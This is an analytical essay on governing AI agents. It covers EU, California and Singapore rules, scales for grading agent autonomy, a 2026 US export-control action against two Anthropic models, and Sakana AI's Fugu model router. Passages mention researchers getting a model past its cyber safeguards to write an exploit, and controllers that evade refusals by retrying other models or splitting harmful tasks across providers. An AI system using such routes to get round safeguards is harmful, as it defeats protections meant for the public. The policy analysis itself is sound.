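Paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice desk even if it moved money with no person involved. If the firm used the same controller to rank job applicants, the duties would apply even if a manager made the final choice. The Act's categories depend more on the area of life a system affects than on how independently it acts. One transparency duty already applies more widely, and if the desk corresponds with suppliers' staff, it has to tell them that they are dealing with an AI system.

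California's regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, come closer to the idea of effective authority. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. A human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the system's output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision, so a clerk who approves everything without reading it would not count.

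### Grading agents by autonomy

Researchers have proposed scales that would let rules depend directly on autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can build a very capable agent that must wait for approval. They also suggest certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may run.

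*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, instead grades how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, calls tools, and decides whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code by itself. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), by Cihon, Stein and colleagues, proposes scoring agents by inspecting the scaffold's code for the actions it permits and the oversight it provides, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent.

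Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends limiting each agent's tools and access, deciding when a person must approve an action, and making named people accountable.

Composed systems are hard to place on these scales. A routing head only chooses between branches, so it would rank near the bottom of the scale by Mitchell and colleagues. In Fugu, though, the large model it picks may edit files and run commands, which ranks much higher. Grading the controller alone would understate how autonomous the system is. The invoice desk also has more than one level on the scale by Feng and colleagues. If the firm requires approval for the first payment to a new account, the clerk is an approver for those payments and an observer for the rest. A certificate for the desk would have to list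 its actions separately or give the highest level among them.

Inspecting the code would work at the invoice desk, where the firm owns the scaffold, but not for a customer of Fugu, because Sakana AI treats the choice of models and the way Fugu coordinates them as proprietary and discloses neither.

### The June 2026 export controls

Fugu went on sale shortly after the US government abruptly applied a capability rule to two Anthropic models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that both models were subject to export controls.

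The order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

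The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every other model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government restricted two models by name over something that much weaker, unrestricted models could also do.

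To block the reported technique, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

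### Fugu as a test case

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, advertised Fugu-Ultra in June as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". It cited the action against Anthropic as a reason not to depend on one supplier, and promised that Fugu would route around any provider that restricted access.

Fugu's pool of models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It excluded Fable 5 and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview because the public could not use them. Sakana AI claimed that a well-directed team of available models could match the restricted ones on benchmarks.

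The promise about export controls was too strong. All three of those workers come from US companies, so the same legal powers could apply to all of them. Fugu can switch to other models if it loses one provider, but an order covering all three would have removed most of its known strength. The current Fugu-Ultra may be less exposed, because Sakana AI now says that its pool is made up of open and specialised models and does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models. A government would find it much harder to withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded.

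The June order was about cybersecurity, so general benchmarks are a poor guide to whether Fugu undermined it. A later product, Fugu Cyber, is more relevant. It scored 86.9 per cent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities. Sakana AI calls this result comparable to those of specialised frontier models such as Mythos Preview. If the comparison holds outside benchmarks, restricting who may use one model will not reliably restrict who can get its abilities.

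Sakana AI does not sell Fugu in the EU, so the EU's rules have not been tested on it. The company says on its product page that it is still working to comply with the EU's data protection law and other EU-specific regulations. Its terms of service, in effect from 28 September (Sakana AI, 2026), also exclude the UK and Switzerland and allow the company to block access by IP address.

If Sakana AI entered the European market, its obligations could depend on whether Fugu counts as a model or a system. The company sells it as "One Model to Command Them All". If the Commission accepted that description, it could consider the whole product's scores when deciding whether to designate Fugu as a systemic-risk model, even if the controller's compute was far below 10²⁵ FLOP. If it treated Fugu as a system, Sakana AI would have the duties of a system provider, and the developers of the workers would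 keep theirs. It would then be unclear whether any single company had to assess what the models can do together.

Authority rules would also be hard to apply to Fugu. Its terms make customers solely responsible for how they use it, and disclaim responsibility for output that depends on third-party services. Yet customers of Fugu-Ultra cannot choose its workers, because the pool is fixed, or tell which worker made a given tool call. An organisation with a legal duty to monitor its AI system would therefore have trouble explaining a harmful action to a regulator.

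### Arguments over capability rules

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator can know all of them and examine each model closely. Far too many organisations use those models for a regulator to do the same with them. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a single letter stopped all of that use. Capability rules can also take effect before anyone has connected a model to a payment tool or built a controller for it. For some dangers, rules are useful only at this stage. If a model explains how to make a weapon, a person can make it, and limits on the AI system's own actions would not help.

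A controller can fall far below every serious compute threshold while directing models that do not. This is not a loophole by itself, because the large models' safeguards still apply when a controller calls them. A model trained to refuse a dangerous request can refuse it whether a person or a program sent it, and the provider's classifiers screen the request on the provider's own servers. When Fable's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's software sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8. The large model's developer also keeps its legal duties to test the model and report incidents.

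That reply works well for a single dangerous request to a single hosted model. It is weaker when a controller tries another model after a refusal, or splits a harmful task among models from different companies. Each provider can look for patterns across the requests it receives from a customer, but it cannot see what the customer sends to other companies. With open models, the operator can remove the safeguards altogether.

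Critics also object that compute is a crude measure. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold, which makes it somewhat less likely to miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train.

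Capability rules can also hinder people whose use is harmless. The June order interrupted ordinary work along with any attacks. A firm that only wanted a second opinion on an invoice would have lost access to Fable for 18 days. The classifier that helped to end the order also blocks more legitimate coding requests than before, as Anthropic acknowledges.

### Arguments over authority rules

An authority rule can apply at the point where harm occurs. A firm loses money when a payment goes to the wrong account, whichever model suggested it and however much compute went into training that model. A rule that someone must confirm every new account by phone still works after the firm replaces its controller or its large model. The firm can also use the same large model to draft letters without the precautions that payments need.

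The main difficulty is enforcement. Regulators cannot inspect every firm that deploys an agent, some firms will describe their systems as less autonomous than they are, and criminals will ignore the rules. One answer is to place the duty on a smaller number of organisations that actions have to pass through. Since October 2025, for example, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer authorises a euro transfer. The check applies whether a clerk or an AI controller makes the payment, and could catch a fraudster's account at the invoice desk. But businesses can opt out when they submit payments in batches, as a busy desk might. Such checks also do not replace controls on the most dangerous models, because no bank is involved when a criminal uses an AI system to break into a computer.

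A rule based only on formal authority can also cover the wrong component. In the advice arrangement, a law that regulated only the component with the payment tool would leave out the adviser, whose text may determine the payment. A deployer could even add a small controller that approves everything and describe the large model as merely a source of advice.

Lawmakers could close this gap by writing rules based on effective authority. A regulator could require firms to test how often a change in the large model's advice changes the action. The test would take much more work than calculating training compute, and the firm would have to repeat it whenever it changed either model. For Fugu, only Sakana AI could run the test, because customers cannot see or replace what the workers send one another.
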